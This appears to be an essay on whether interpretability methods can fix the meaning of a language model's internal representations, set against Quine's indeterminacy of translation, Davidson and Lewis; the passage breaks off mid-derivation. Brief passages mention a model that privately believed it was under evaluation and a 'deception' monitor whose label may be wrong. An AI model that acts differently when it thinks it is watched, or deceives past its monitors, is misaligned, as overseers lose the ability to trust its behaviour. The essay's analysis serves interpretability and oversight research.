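# Can interpretability determine what an AI system's representations mean?

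## What does interpretability look for inside a model?

Interpretability means explaining what an AI system is doing in terms a human can understand. Researchers mostly study the numbers a model computes between input and output, and they describe what they find in ordinary words such as "truth", "reward" or "deception". Whether those words are right is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that a linguist translating a completely unknown language might have all possible evidence and still face several translations that fit it equally well.

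A small case shows where the words come from. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a direction called "altruistic" inside Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The experimenters took pairs of responses, one meant to show altruism and one meant not to, and had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, rate each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. They kept the pairs in which the first response scored at least 50 and the second scored less. They then ran the responses through Qwen, recorded its internal numbers at each layer, averaged them over each response, and subtracted:

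$$x^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left(P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs the experimenters kept, $\ell$ is the layer, and $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the averaged numbers for the altruistic and the other response in pair $i$. If the altruistic responses averaged (3, 1, 5) and the others (1, 1, 6), the result would be (2, 0, −1), an arrow pointing from the other responses towards the altruistic ones. The experimenters concentrated on layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

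The arrow named "altruistic" may point towards altruism, but it may also point towards warm phrasing or whatever GPT-4.1-mini tends to score highly, since the two groups of responses could have differed in those respects too. This uncertainty comes up often because researchers now name directions in bulk. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies much the same subtraction to 240 character traits, such as "acerbic" and "speculative", using prompts written by a language model to encourage or suppress each one. Sometimes the method itself gives reason to question the name. For the "evil" direction in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the researchers had models continue a text about a man called Alex, who delights in the suffering of others in one version and is a natural helper in the other. The resulting direction might have to do with being malicious, or only with writing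 about a malicious man, which people can do without being malicious themselves.

### The working vocabulary

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of *layers*, each of which refines the result of the one before. The word "bank" has the same representation in "river bank" and "bank loan" when it enters the stack, but the surrounding words make the two representations different by the later layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of input. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) estimates that this list has over 10,000 numbers per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024; the exact figure is proprietary. A list of numbers specifies a point in a space, so researchers speak of *directions* in that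 space, such as the "altruistic" direction.

A *feature* is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers treat as a unit of representation. Early work on image models found single neurons, each one number in a list of activations, that seemed to stand for red or for a vertical edge. In larger models, researchers found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this led to the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Whether single neurons can serve as the unit is still open. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) select individual neurons in open models and find that these can be used to steer behaviour about as well as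 trained methods, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect a chosen property from an activation. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Chalmers describes an example by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to detect, from the network's activations alone, whether square e4 held a black tile.

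An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations, made to see what changes downstream. In the Othello case, the researchers changed the activation from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, and the network then made moves that suited a white tile. Another kind of intervention, activation patching, is used to find which activations matter for an output. For example, a model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" answers "Paris", but loses that answer when researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restore the original activations one place at a time and note which restorations bring "Paris" back.

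Researchers must decide in advance what a probe looks for, but a *sparse autoencoder* can find features without that choice. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the model's activations through a middle layer in which almost every unit must be zero, so it has to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The largest one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, though other bridges could also activate the unit. When the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation, but Chalmers is uneasy about that count because Claude itself did the interpreting.

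A *circuit* is a part of a network said to carry out a particular computation. The standard small example is a circuit that continues a repeated phrase. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again later. One component has marked each token with the token before it. At the second "Mrs", another component locates the earlier token marked "Mrs", which is "Dalloway", and raises the probability of "Dalloway" as the next word.

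Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve on the Jacobian lens, which turns the activation at an intermediate layer into a list of words by calculating how small changes at that layer would affect later ones. With such a tool, a person no longer chooses the label, but the label is still in human vocabulary, and someone still has to check whether it fits.

### Information, use and content

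The Othello researchers had good reason to go beyond probing. A successful probe shows that an activation carries *information* about the tile on e4, meaning that an observer could infer the tile's state from the activation. Tree rings carry information about past droughts in the same sense, though the tree doesn't use that information. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that probes establish a correlation but don't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

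An intervention tests whether a model *uses* a representation. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on a direction between joy and anger, which the experimenters had located with a probe. They pushed the model's activations along this direction, and three raters who did not know which way agreed that the emotional tone of the output had shifted as intended. Pushing towards joy left the writing fluent, while pushing towards anger produced incoherent text, most of it garbled profanity. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to produce its output. It is weaker evidence that the direction is labelled correctly, since we would expect garbled profanity from a direction for swearing as well as from one for anger.

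The *content* of a representation is what it means or is about, and a label is meant to state that content. According to Williams and colleagues, content is hard to discuss partly because researchers use "feature" for both the pattern inside the model and the thing outside that the pattern stands for. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature," for example, can mean a direction in activation space or a property of a photograph. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content.

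Content, unlike mere information, can be wrong. Chalmers mentions the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's condition that a state counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. If the Othello network is in a state whose content is *black tile on e4*, and the tile is white, the network has misrepresented the board. If the state is merely correlated with black tiles, a white tile on e4 weakens the correlation a little, but nothing has been misrepresented. Most theories of what gives a state its content draw on information, use, or both, but they disagree about how. A researcher can measure how well the "altruistic" direction separates two sets of responses and how far it shifts the model's behaviour, but those measurements alone don't show that the direction represents altruism.

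### Concepts and attitudes

Correctly labeling a model's concepts may not reveal its propositional attitudes. A *concept* is a reusable representation of a kind or property, such as *bridge*, from which thoughts can be built. A *propositional attitude* is a state, such as belief or desire, directed at a claim that can be true or false. For example, someone might believe that the bridge is closed or want it to be. In Chalmers's example, researchers monitoring a model see that its concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The model might be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and the list of active concepts would be the same in both cases.

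Identifying the proposition would still not be enough, because a system can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. Williams and colleagues contrast believing that the house is on fire with intending to bring it about that the house is on fire.

Sparse autoencoders give, at best, something like the words of a sentence without the grammar. Researchers have made some progress on recovering the grammar. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe picks out names in the input, another picks out countries, and a third determines which name the model has bound to which country. Together they produce a simple proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*. The method works for simple kinds of fact chosen in advance, and like other probing, it has no obvious extension from belief-like states to goals.

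Some features may not be concepts. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for "sycophancy" that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept of it, so the feature may track a trait of the model rather than a concept the model has. The same doubt applies to the "altruistic" direction.

Some recent findings attribute beliefs to a model, as well as concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. This is a more specific claim than that a concept of evaluation was active, which could also mean that the model was wondering whether it was in a test, had concluded that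 it was not, or was reading a document about exams. One can make the claim without holding that Claude has a mind, since Chalmers proposes a thinner notion of attitude on which even a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another. The thinner notion still distinguishes between attitudes, and an account of deception needs that distinction because deception is usually defined as requiring an intention to mislead.

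### Two ways for a label to be in doubt

Suppose that two labels fit everything researchers have observed about a direction. This may be a case of *underdetermination*, where the available evidence does not decide between the labels, though one of them may be true. For example, nobody can now find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, but there was a number. Or it may be a case of *indeterminacy*, where no fact makes one label correct rather than the other. For example, Shakespeare never tells us Hamlet's blood type, and we cannot discover it because there is no more to Hamlet than what the play settles.

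Interpretability offers examples of underdetermination. Sharkey and colleagues cite a direction in BERT, an older language model from Google, that seemed to mean different things depending on which dataset researchers used to examine it. Someone who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt their label for the direction. More data exposed the problem, as we should expect if the problem was limited evidence. Quine made a stronger claim about translation, that even all the evidence leaves no fact for the translator to be right or wrong about.

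The difference matters to the growing number of people who have to act on labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards monitoring models and investigating incidents of misbehaviour. He writes that those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

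Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a direction called "deception" is active, but "playing a role" fits the test results just as well. If the label is underdetermined, the operator has a reason to run more tests and should treat the alarm as possibly mistaken until the results are in. If the label is indeterminate, neither reading is the true one, so more tests would be pointless. The operator could still use the direction to predict what the model will do, since both readings give the same predictions, but could not correctly tell a regulator that the model was deceiving its users rather than playing a role.

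### In what sense a model may be alien

Sharkey and colleagues raise the possibility that models do not divide up the world as people do, and that the cognition that researchers are trying to read is in some respects alien. This would make labels more worrying. Training adjusts a network's internal weights step by step to reduce its errors on a task. Any way of sorting inputs that lowers the error will do, even if people would not find it natural or have a word for it.

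There are hints of this in the Eiffel Tower research. Researchers found the part of a model that mattered for the answer "Paris" and retrained it to give "Rome". The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome for travellers who wanted to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Models of this kind also seem to process "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that the method failed to reach a robust representation of the concepts and propositions involved. Another possibility is that the model stored the information only in this piecemeal way, so that nothing inside it corresponded to what a person has in mind when placing the tower in a city.

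Language models are trained mostly on text written by people, whose word choices reflect their concepts. Picking up the distinctions behind those words can help a model predict them, so a model that predicts well may have learned those distinctions. Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use. He is less sure whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he believes they can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. If he is wrong about that, a direction labeled "bridge" might sort sentences much as an English speaker would without representing anything about actual bridges.

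## What did Quine's radical translation show?

A speaker of an unknown language might utter some sentence on exactly the occasions when an English speaker would say "There's a bridge", but that wouldn't settle whether any word in the sentence stood for bridges. Quine explored this problem through a thought experiment he called *radical translation*, in which a linguist tries to translate the language of a people no outsider has ever contacted. A translator from Frisian can use its resemblance to English, and a translator from Hungarian can use equivalents handed down by a shared culture. Quine's linguist has neither of these aids and no interpreter, so the only evidence is what reaches the speaker's senses and what the speaker then says and does.

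### From "gavagai" to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. The remark could equally mean "Animal" or "White". To choose between these, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits, other animals and other white things, and note each time whether the speaker agrees. Listening for longer wouldn't be enough, because someone who says "Rabbit" on seeing a rabbit doesn't usually add "Animal", even though they would agree to both.

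To learn from a speaker's answers, the linguist must know which responses count as agreement. Suppose the speaker answers every question with either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's own statements and see which word the speaker replies with, since people mostly agree with what they have just said. The linguist can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which one upsets the speaker less. These tests yield only a working hypothesis, and if the rest of the translation goes badly, the linguist may have to guess again which word means agreement.

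Quine sums up the results of all possible questioning in what he calls the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence. For a sentence $S$, and one speaker at one time, it is a pair of classes:

$$\text{SM}(S) = \langle A_S, N_S \rangle$$

$A_S$ contains every stimulation that would prompt the speaker to assent to $S$, and $N_S$ every stimulation that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, together with whatever reaches the other senses. Quine chose stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. A stimulation belongs to $A_S$ only if it would reverse the speaker's answer, from dissent after some earlier stimulation to assent after this one. Without this condition, if a speaker knew that a friend was away tracking a giraffe and so assented to "He is tracking a giraffe" all day, everything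 the speaker saw that day would become part of the sentence's stimulus meaning.

Stimulus meaning covers what a speaker would say, so it includes the answers the speaker is disposed to give to questions nobody ever asks, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. Quine therefore allows linguists, in principle, everything the speaker would say in any circumstances, and his argument does not depend on their having too little time in the field.

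The stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will never match perfectly. Quine imagines a local fly that stays near rabbits. A villager who sees the fly above some moving grass will say yes to "Gavagai?", while the linguist, who knows nothing about the fly, sees only moving grass. The linguist will sensibly attribute the mismatch to local knowledge. But Quine doubts that any experiment could separate what "Gavagai" means from what everyone in the village knows about rabbits.

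Quine at first wrote as if the linguist and the speaker could receive the same stimulation, but different people have different nerves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he eventually settled for a weaker condition on sentences that report what is in view. If an occasion disposes one speaker to assent to such a sentence, it must dispose the others to assent as well.

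With these methods the linguist can translate "Gavagai" and similar sentences, at the ordinary risk of being wrong. The linguist can also identify some logical words. For example, an expression means "not" if adding it to a short sentence reverses the speaker's assent or dissent. Most of the language can't be translated this way, including talk of ancestors, duties and last year's harvest. To translate the rest, the linguist cuts sentences into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings *analytical hypotheses*. Together they form a manual that supplies an English translation for every sentence the speaker could utter. The manual has to agree with the translations the linguist has already tested, but for most sentences the linguist has no way to test the translation independently of the manual.

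### Rabbits, stages and parts

The trouble starts when the linguist moves from translating the sentence "Gavagai" to translating the word "gavagai". The linguist naturally takes the word to apply to rabbits, but it might instead apply to *undetached rabbit parts*, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to *rabbit stages*, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit stage and many undetached rabbit parts, and none of these is ever in view without a rabbit. A speaker would therefore assent in the same circumstances on all three readings. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts and at its present stage.

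An obvious remedy is to point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit, so "Evet" would seem to favour whole rabbits. But the linguist can ask this only after deciding which expression means "is the same as", and that decision is another analytical hypothesis. Two manuals can make it differently:

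| | Manual 1 | Manual 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| The expression that joins the two pointings | is the same as | belongs to the same animal as |
| Correct answer for the ear and foot of one rabbit | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer for the ears of two rabbits | No | No |

The second manual is clumsier, but Quine argued that the speaker's answers don't count against it as long as the linguist makes compensating changes elsewhere, such as in the translation of plurals and number words.

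### Reference and whole sentences

*On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (Quine, 1970) explains that "gavagai" illustrates only the *inscrutability of reference*, the claim that nothing settles which objects a word picks out. Many readers had thought the whole doctrine rested on this famous example. As a complete sentence, "Gavagai" has a good translation, since "There's a rabbit" and "There's a rabbit stage" would draw assent on the same occasions. The *indeterminacy of translation* in Quine's stricter sense is the claim that two manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and yet translate the same whole sentence in ways that no one could regard as paraphrases of each other, so that one translation might even be true and the other false.

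Quine's argument about reference is much stronger than his argument about whole sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he eventually spoke of a "trivial proof" of the inscrutability of reference, but called the claim about whole sentences a "conjecture". His proof uses *proxy functions*. A proxy function is an explicit one-to-one transformation defined over all the objects that a language is about (Quine, quoted in Reynolds, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*). It assigns each object a stand-in that no other object shares.

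Take a world of three objects: a rabbit called Flora, a dog called Rex, and the Eiffel Tower. Rex is chasing Flora, and only the Tower is tall. Let the proxy function $f$ swap Flora and the Tower and leave Rex alone. We now reinterpret the language to match. The name "Flora" refers to the Tower, "the Tower" refers to the rabbit, and "Rex" still refers to Rex. Each predicate applies to the stand-ins of the things it used to apply to:

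| Predicate | Applied to | Now applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "is a rabbit" | Flora | the Tower |
| "is an animal" | Flora, Rex | the Tower, Rex |
| "is tall" | the Tower | Flora |
| "is chasing" | Rex and Flora, in that order | Rex and the Tower, in that order |

"Flora is a rabbit" was true because "is a rabbit" applied to the rabbit Flora. It is still true because "Flora" now refers to the Tower and "is a rabbit" now applies to the Tower. "Flora is tall" was false and still is, because "is tall" now applies only to the rabbit. "The Tower is an animal" was also false and still is, because "the Tower" now refers to the rabbit and "is an animal" no longer applies to the rabbit. "Rex is an animal" and "Rex is chasing Flora" both stay true. The second is true even though no dog is chasing the Tower, because "is chasing" now expresses a different relation, which holds between two things when the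 stand-in of one is chasing the stand-in of the other.

The same reasoning works for any name and predicate. If $a$ is the object that a name referred to, $F$ is the set of things that a predicate applied to, and $f[F]$ is the set of their stand-ins, then

$$a \in F \iff f(a) \in f[F]$$

because $f$ never sends two objects to the same place. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts, so they come out as before. Sentences with "every" and "some" survive as well, since the swap rearranges the three objects without adding or removing any. "Something is tall" used to be true because of the Tower and is now true because of Flora. "Is identical to" needs no reinterpretation, because different objects have different stand-ins. So every sentence in this language keeps its truth value, although two of the three names have changed what they refer to.

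Quine preferred a function that works for physical objects in general, mapping each object to the rest of the universe. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout, illustrates this with the sentence "Harry is tall". On the new reading, "Harry" refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to anything that consists of the universe minus a tall thing. The sentence is still true exactly when Harry is tall.

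The proxy argument proves that the truth values of sentences do not fix the reference of words. To conclude that nothing fixes it, one must also rule out other candidates, such as causation. People say "Flora" because they have dealt with a rabbit, not with a tower in Paris. The philosopher Robert Williams (2007) observes in *Gavagai again* that causal requirements would exclude many of the wilder reinterpretations but not the gavagai cases, since speakers who interact with a rabbit also interact with its parts and stages. So only someone who has already dismissed causal ties should take the proxy argument to establish inscrutability. The rabbit stages are a problem for more theories of reference, but there is no comparably short proof that they fit a whole language.

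### Chomsky's objection

Quine's argument about translating whole sentences starts from the fact that physical theories go beyond observation. Suppose two theories, A and B, fit every possible observation but contradict each other about what lies behind the observations. We believe A, and we meet a foreign physicist and translate all her reports of what can be seen. Quine claims that we could still be free to translate her theory as either A or B.

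If one of these translations were simpler, we would prefer it. If both were too contorted, we would do better to credit her with some third theory, or with none. But A and B might both work tolerably well, each awkward in different places. New experiments would not help us choose, because A and B predict the same results. Questioning her would not help either, because we would have to translate her answers, and we could make them fit using either manual. We would probably keep whichever manual we thought of first.

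Nobody has written two such manuals for a real language. Quine mentions a small-scale example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, about ways of treating numbers as sets. John von Neumann took each number to be the set of all smaller numbers, so that 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo took each number after zero to be the set containing only the number before it, so that 5 is {4}. Ordinary arithmetic is the same on both schemes, but "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's and false on Zermelo's. Quine concedes that the example is limited, since that sentence is nonsense until someone decides to treat numbers as sets.

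Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had found only underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle what a sentence means, and had presented it as indeterminacy, meaning that there is no fact to settle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarises his argument. Any body of data is compatible with more than one theory, in physics as much as in linguistics. Physicists do not infer from this that there is no fact about what tables are made of, and Chomsky saw no more reason for linguists to infer that there is no fact about what a sentence means.

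Quine replied in the same year that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of science. Observation doesn't settle our theory of nature, but even if we choose one, and so settle for us every physical fact, including the facts about the speaker's body, both translations remain possible. The indeterminacy therefore remains even given "the whole truth about nature", a phrase the encyclopedia quotes. Quine was also a physicalist who held that nothing happens, "not the flicker of a thought", without some physical change. So on his view, if the physical facts don't settle a question about meaning, no other facts can.

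This is a good answer to the charge of confusion. Chomsky asked why translation should differ from physics, and Quine had named a difference, which is that linguists can disagree about a translation while agreeing about every physical fact. But naming this difference doesn't show that such a disagreement could arise. The 1970 argument covers only what the foreign physicist would say and how it relates to what she observes. The whole truth about nature also includes how her brain works, how she learned her words and which things have affected her use of them. Even if her answers leave the choice between A and B open, these other facts might settle it.

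Robert Kirk turned this gap into a dilemma, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. If Quine assumes that the only facts about translation are which observation sentences match, it follows from that assumption alone that theoretical sentences have no determinate translation, and his appeal to rival physical theories adds nothing. If he doesn't assume this, other facts could favour one translation, and the existence of rival theories doesn't rule that out.

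Quine's argument has a problem even if we consider only behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a translation presumably has to preserve the links among sentences as well as their links to observation, since someone who accepts one sentence of a theory becomes more likely to accept certain others. Suppose the foreign physicist treats one theoretical sentence as strong support for another. If the manual for B translates them as unrelated sentences, while the manual for A preserves the support, her reasoning is evidence for the manual for A. Two manuals might pass this test for every pair of sentences and still conflict, but Quine gave no reason to expect that. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and suspects that the degree is not very high, which seems right for whole sentences.

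### Evans on white rabbits

Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), attacked the claim about reference, where Quine was on firmer ground. Words combine with other words, and a reading that suits "gavagai" on its own may fail once an adjective joins it. Suppose that speakers assent to the native phrase for "white gavagai" in front of a white rabbit, but not in front of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, what does "white" apply to? As Williams sets out the argument, each plausible answer fails:

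- If "white" applies to all white things, the brown rabbit's foot is both white and a rabbit part, so the speakers should have assented.
- If "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits, the phrase works for rabbits, but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, houses cause no problem. But the white foot is itself a white thing, so its parts count as white rabbit parts, and the speakers should again have assented to the brown rabbit.

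Jerry Fodor later added a simpler case, in which a language has one word for rabbits and another for ears. If the first word actually meant "undetached rabbit part", then "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" should be true, because an ear still on its rabbit is such a part, but speakers will reject the sentence.

These arguments use only the evidence Quine allows, which is assent and dissent. They also show that a rival reading is easier to describe than to apply consistently across a language. But they are less effective against the reading that refers to rabbit stages, because a momentary stage of a brown rabbit with a white foot is not white, and no rabbit stage is an ear. Evans thought that this reading would fail on tense instead, since it is hard to see how "A rabbit was running" could be true of something that exists only for an instant. Williams answers with a semantics in which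 a present stage "was running" if an earlier stage of the same animal falls under "running". Counting can be handled in a similar way. A hutch that holds one rabbit all day contains endlessly many rabbit stages, but the translator can count stages of the same animal as one.

Evans conceded that he had refuted only the proposals he tried, and Williams gives undetached parts a more elaborate semantics too. He relates each tiny part to the other parts of the same rabbit, much as he relates a stage to earlier and later stages. If the relation also varies with the noun, a translator could say that a speck of fur is a "white gavagai" only if the specks related to it across the whole rabbit are white, and that the same speck belongs to a "white foot" if the related specks across the foot are white. The brown rabbit would then no longer count as white, although Fodor's case would still need an answer.

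Evans's test does not rule out proxy functions. When a proxy function swaps the rabbit and the Tower, "white" and "rabbit" change what they apply to by the same rule, so anything that was a white rabbit has a stand-in that satisfies both words. The test can rule out undetached parts because they don't come from a one-to-one swap. A rabbit has many parts, and some of them differ in colour from the rabbit. To exclude proxies, Evans would need his other principle, that a theory of a language should be as simple as possible and that a word should apply to things whose boundaries its speakers are sensitive to. His argument about combination also doesn't address the indeterminacy of whole sentences, since he was asking only how words divide up what they refer to.

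### What counts as evidence

Quine would have accepted Evans's principle as practical advice. Linguists assume that a short word is more likely to stand for a whole rabbit than for a part of one. They also distrust translations that attribute absurd beliefs to speakers, a rule that Donald Davidson later developed into the principle of charity. Quine accepted that such rules help linguists choose between translation manuals, but he did not think the rules were facts about the speaker or that they made the chosen manual correct.

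Quine treated physics differently, allowing a theory's simplicity to count as a reason to believe it. His defence is that physicists always speak from within some theory, and within it they can call a statement true without further qualification. But we want to ask what a foreigner means before we have adopted any translation manual, and two manuals that fit all the behaviour can give opposite answers. This defence works only if fit with behaviour is all the evidence there is. A critic may reply that "meaning" is a theoretical term like "molecule", and that the best overall explanation of speech tells us what people mean. Yoes makes this objection and finds it odd that Quine, who did so much to discredit the demand that theoretical terms reduce to observation, imposed that demand on meaning. According to this objection, indeterminacy is unsurprising if the evidence has already been restricted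 to behaviour.

Quine made this restriction deliberately, writing that looking deep into the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible. People learn a language from what others can see and hear, and two speakers with very different nervous systems can use a word in the same way, so he regarded the details of a speaker's nervous system as a private matter. He allowed that a bilingual might have a scheme of translation somewhere in the nerves, but said that another bilingual could have a conflicting scheme and still speak each language in just the same way.

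That reply assumes that if two people speak alike, differences inside them cannot make their words differ in meaning. Someone who thinks that meaning depends partly on the causes of speech will reject this assumption, and may hope that the difference between the two bilinguals would reveal what each means. Quine warned that although we may expect a distinct mechanism behind every genuinely distinct state of mind, we should not expect one behind every distinction that our vocabulary of belief and meaning allows. Researchers who can inspect and alter the states behind a model's answers have the evidence that Quine left out, but they would still have to say which internal difference makes a word apply to rabbits rather than to rabbit stages.

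## What does interpretive charity assume?

Quine treated the linguist's distrust of absurd translations as only a useful habit, but his student Donald Davidson thought nobody could begin to interpret a speaker without assuming that the speaker was mostly right about obvious things. Davidson's version of the problem is *radical interpretation*, working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, from scratch.

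An interpreter has to find beliefs and meanings together because what people say depends on both. A woman standing in the rain says "Es regnet" partly because of what the sentence means in her language and partly because of what she believes about the weather. We could infer either from the other, but at first we know neither. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson let the interpreter start from the fact that she holds the sentence true, which the interpreter can know without knowing what it means.

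Under the *principle of charity*, the interpreter breaks the circle by fixing the beliefs first. If a woman says "Es regnet" while getting wet, the interpreter assumes she believes that it is raining, and concludes that the sentence is true in her language if and only if it is raining. The interpreter then tests this on other days and against other sentences. Such tests can rule out some strange theories, such as one on which "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. That theory gets the sentence's truth value right, since the sentence is true and grass is green, but it fails on her other sentences because she uses "Schnee" around snow and not around grass.

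Charity doesn't always settle what a speaker means. Suppose someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". We could decide that by "blue" she means green and her belief about emeralds is true, or that she means blue and her belief is false. Davidson held that either choice is acceptable if the interpreter sticks to it, and that nothing in the world makes one of them the right one. Unlike Quine, he didn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. The comparison fits the swap of Flora and the Eiffel Tower, which doesn't change the truth value of any sentence. It fits the emerald case less well, because converting a temperature to another scale never makes an accurate measurement wrong, but switching interpretations changes whether the speaker's belief is true.

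### Lewis's six constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle his beliefs, desires and meanings. He supposed that we know all these facts, including the state of every particle in Karl's body, his whole history, and what causes what. Quine had thought it inappropriate to look inside the speaker's head, but Lewis put no limit on the physical evidence. He wanted to know how the physical facts could make it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, and wasn't proposing a method for anyone to use.

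His answer relies on six principles, which he took from common sense about people and not from psychology:

- *Charity.* Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, in our opinion.
- *Rationalization.* His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea.
- *Truthfulness.* Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and they expect this of each other. If "lionlay" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and should believe there is a lion when he hears it.
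- *Generativity.* A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation.* His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy.
- *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis answered the complaint that charity relies on nothing better than our own opinion by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. But he rejected the crude version of charity, which gives Karl, the person being interpreted, our beliefs. If Karl's life has given him misleading evidence, we should credit him with the mistakes we would have made in his place. This version assumes that Karl shares our way of learning from evidence and some of our basic values, at least roughly. Even these can vary with upbringing, which affects how cautiously Karl generalises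 from a few cases and which foods he enjoys.

Lewis allowed that these constraints might leave more than one solution. Quine's examples convinced him that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle what the individual words refer to. He also conceded that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint, several may be equally good compromises, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, desires, or means by whole sentences. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, they would have proved that we had not yet found them all. He called this a credo, and it is only that, because it treats any counterexample as evidence of a missing constraint. The attitude is reasonable towards people, since we have a great deal of common-sense knowledge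 about them, but it is harder to defend for a machine, where common sense may not give us any further constraints.

### Choices alone do not separate belief from desire

Lewis hoped to make Rationalization precise with decision theory, on which Karl does whatever has the highest *expected utility*. To calculate this, we multiply the value Karl places on each outcome by the probability he gives it, and add up the results. Suppose he would give up something worth exactly 1 unit to him for a ticket that wins a prize if it rains. He may give rain a probability of 0.5 and value the prize at 2, or give it a probability of 0.25 and value the prize at 4, since the product is 1 in both cases.

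We could try to separate these readings by offering Karl a ticket that wins the same prize if the day stays dry. If he thinks that rain has a probability of 0.25 and values the prize at 4, the dry ticket should be worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 to him. Suppose that he values it at only 1, just like the rain ticket. This seems to show that he thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. But he may still think that rain is unlikely, if he cares less about the prize on a dry day, as he might if it were an umbrella:

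| | Rain is as likely as not | Rain is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of the prize in the rain | 2 | 4 |
| Value of the prize on a dry day | 2 | 4/3 |
| Value of the rain ticket | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 |
| Value of the dry ticket | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 |

The same adjustment works for any set of choices. Let $P(s)$ be the probability Karl gives to a state of the world $s$, and $U(a,s)$ the value to him of doing $a$ in that state. Then

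$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s) = \sum_s \big[k_s P(s)\big]\left[\frac{U(a,s)}{k_s}\right]$$

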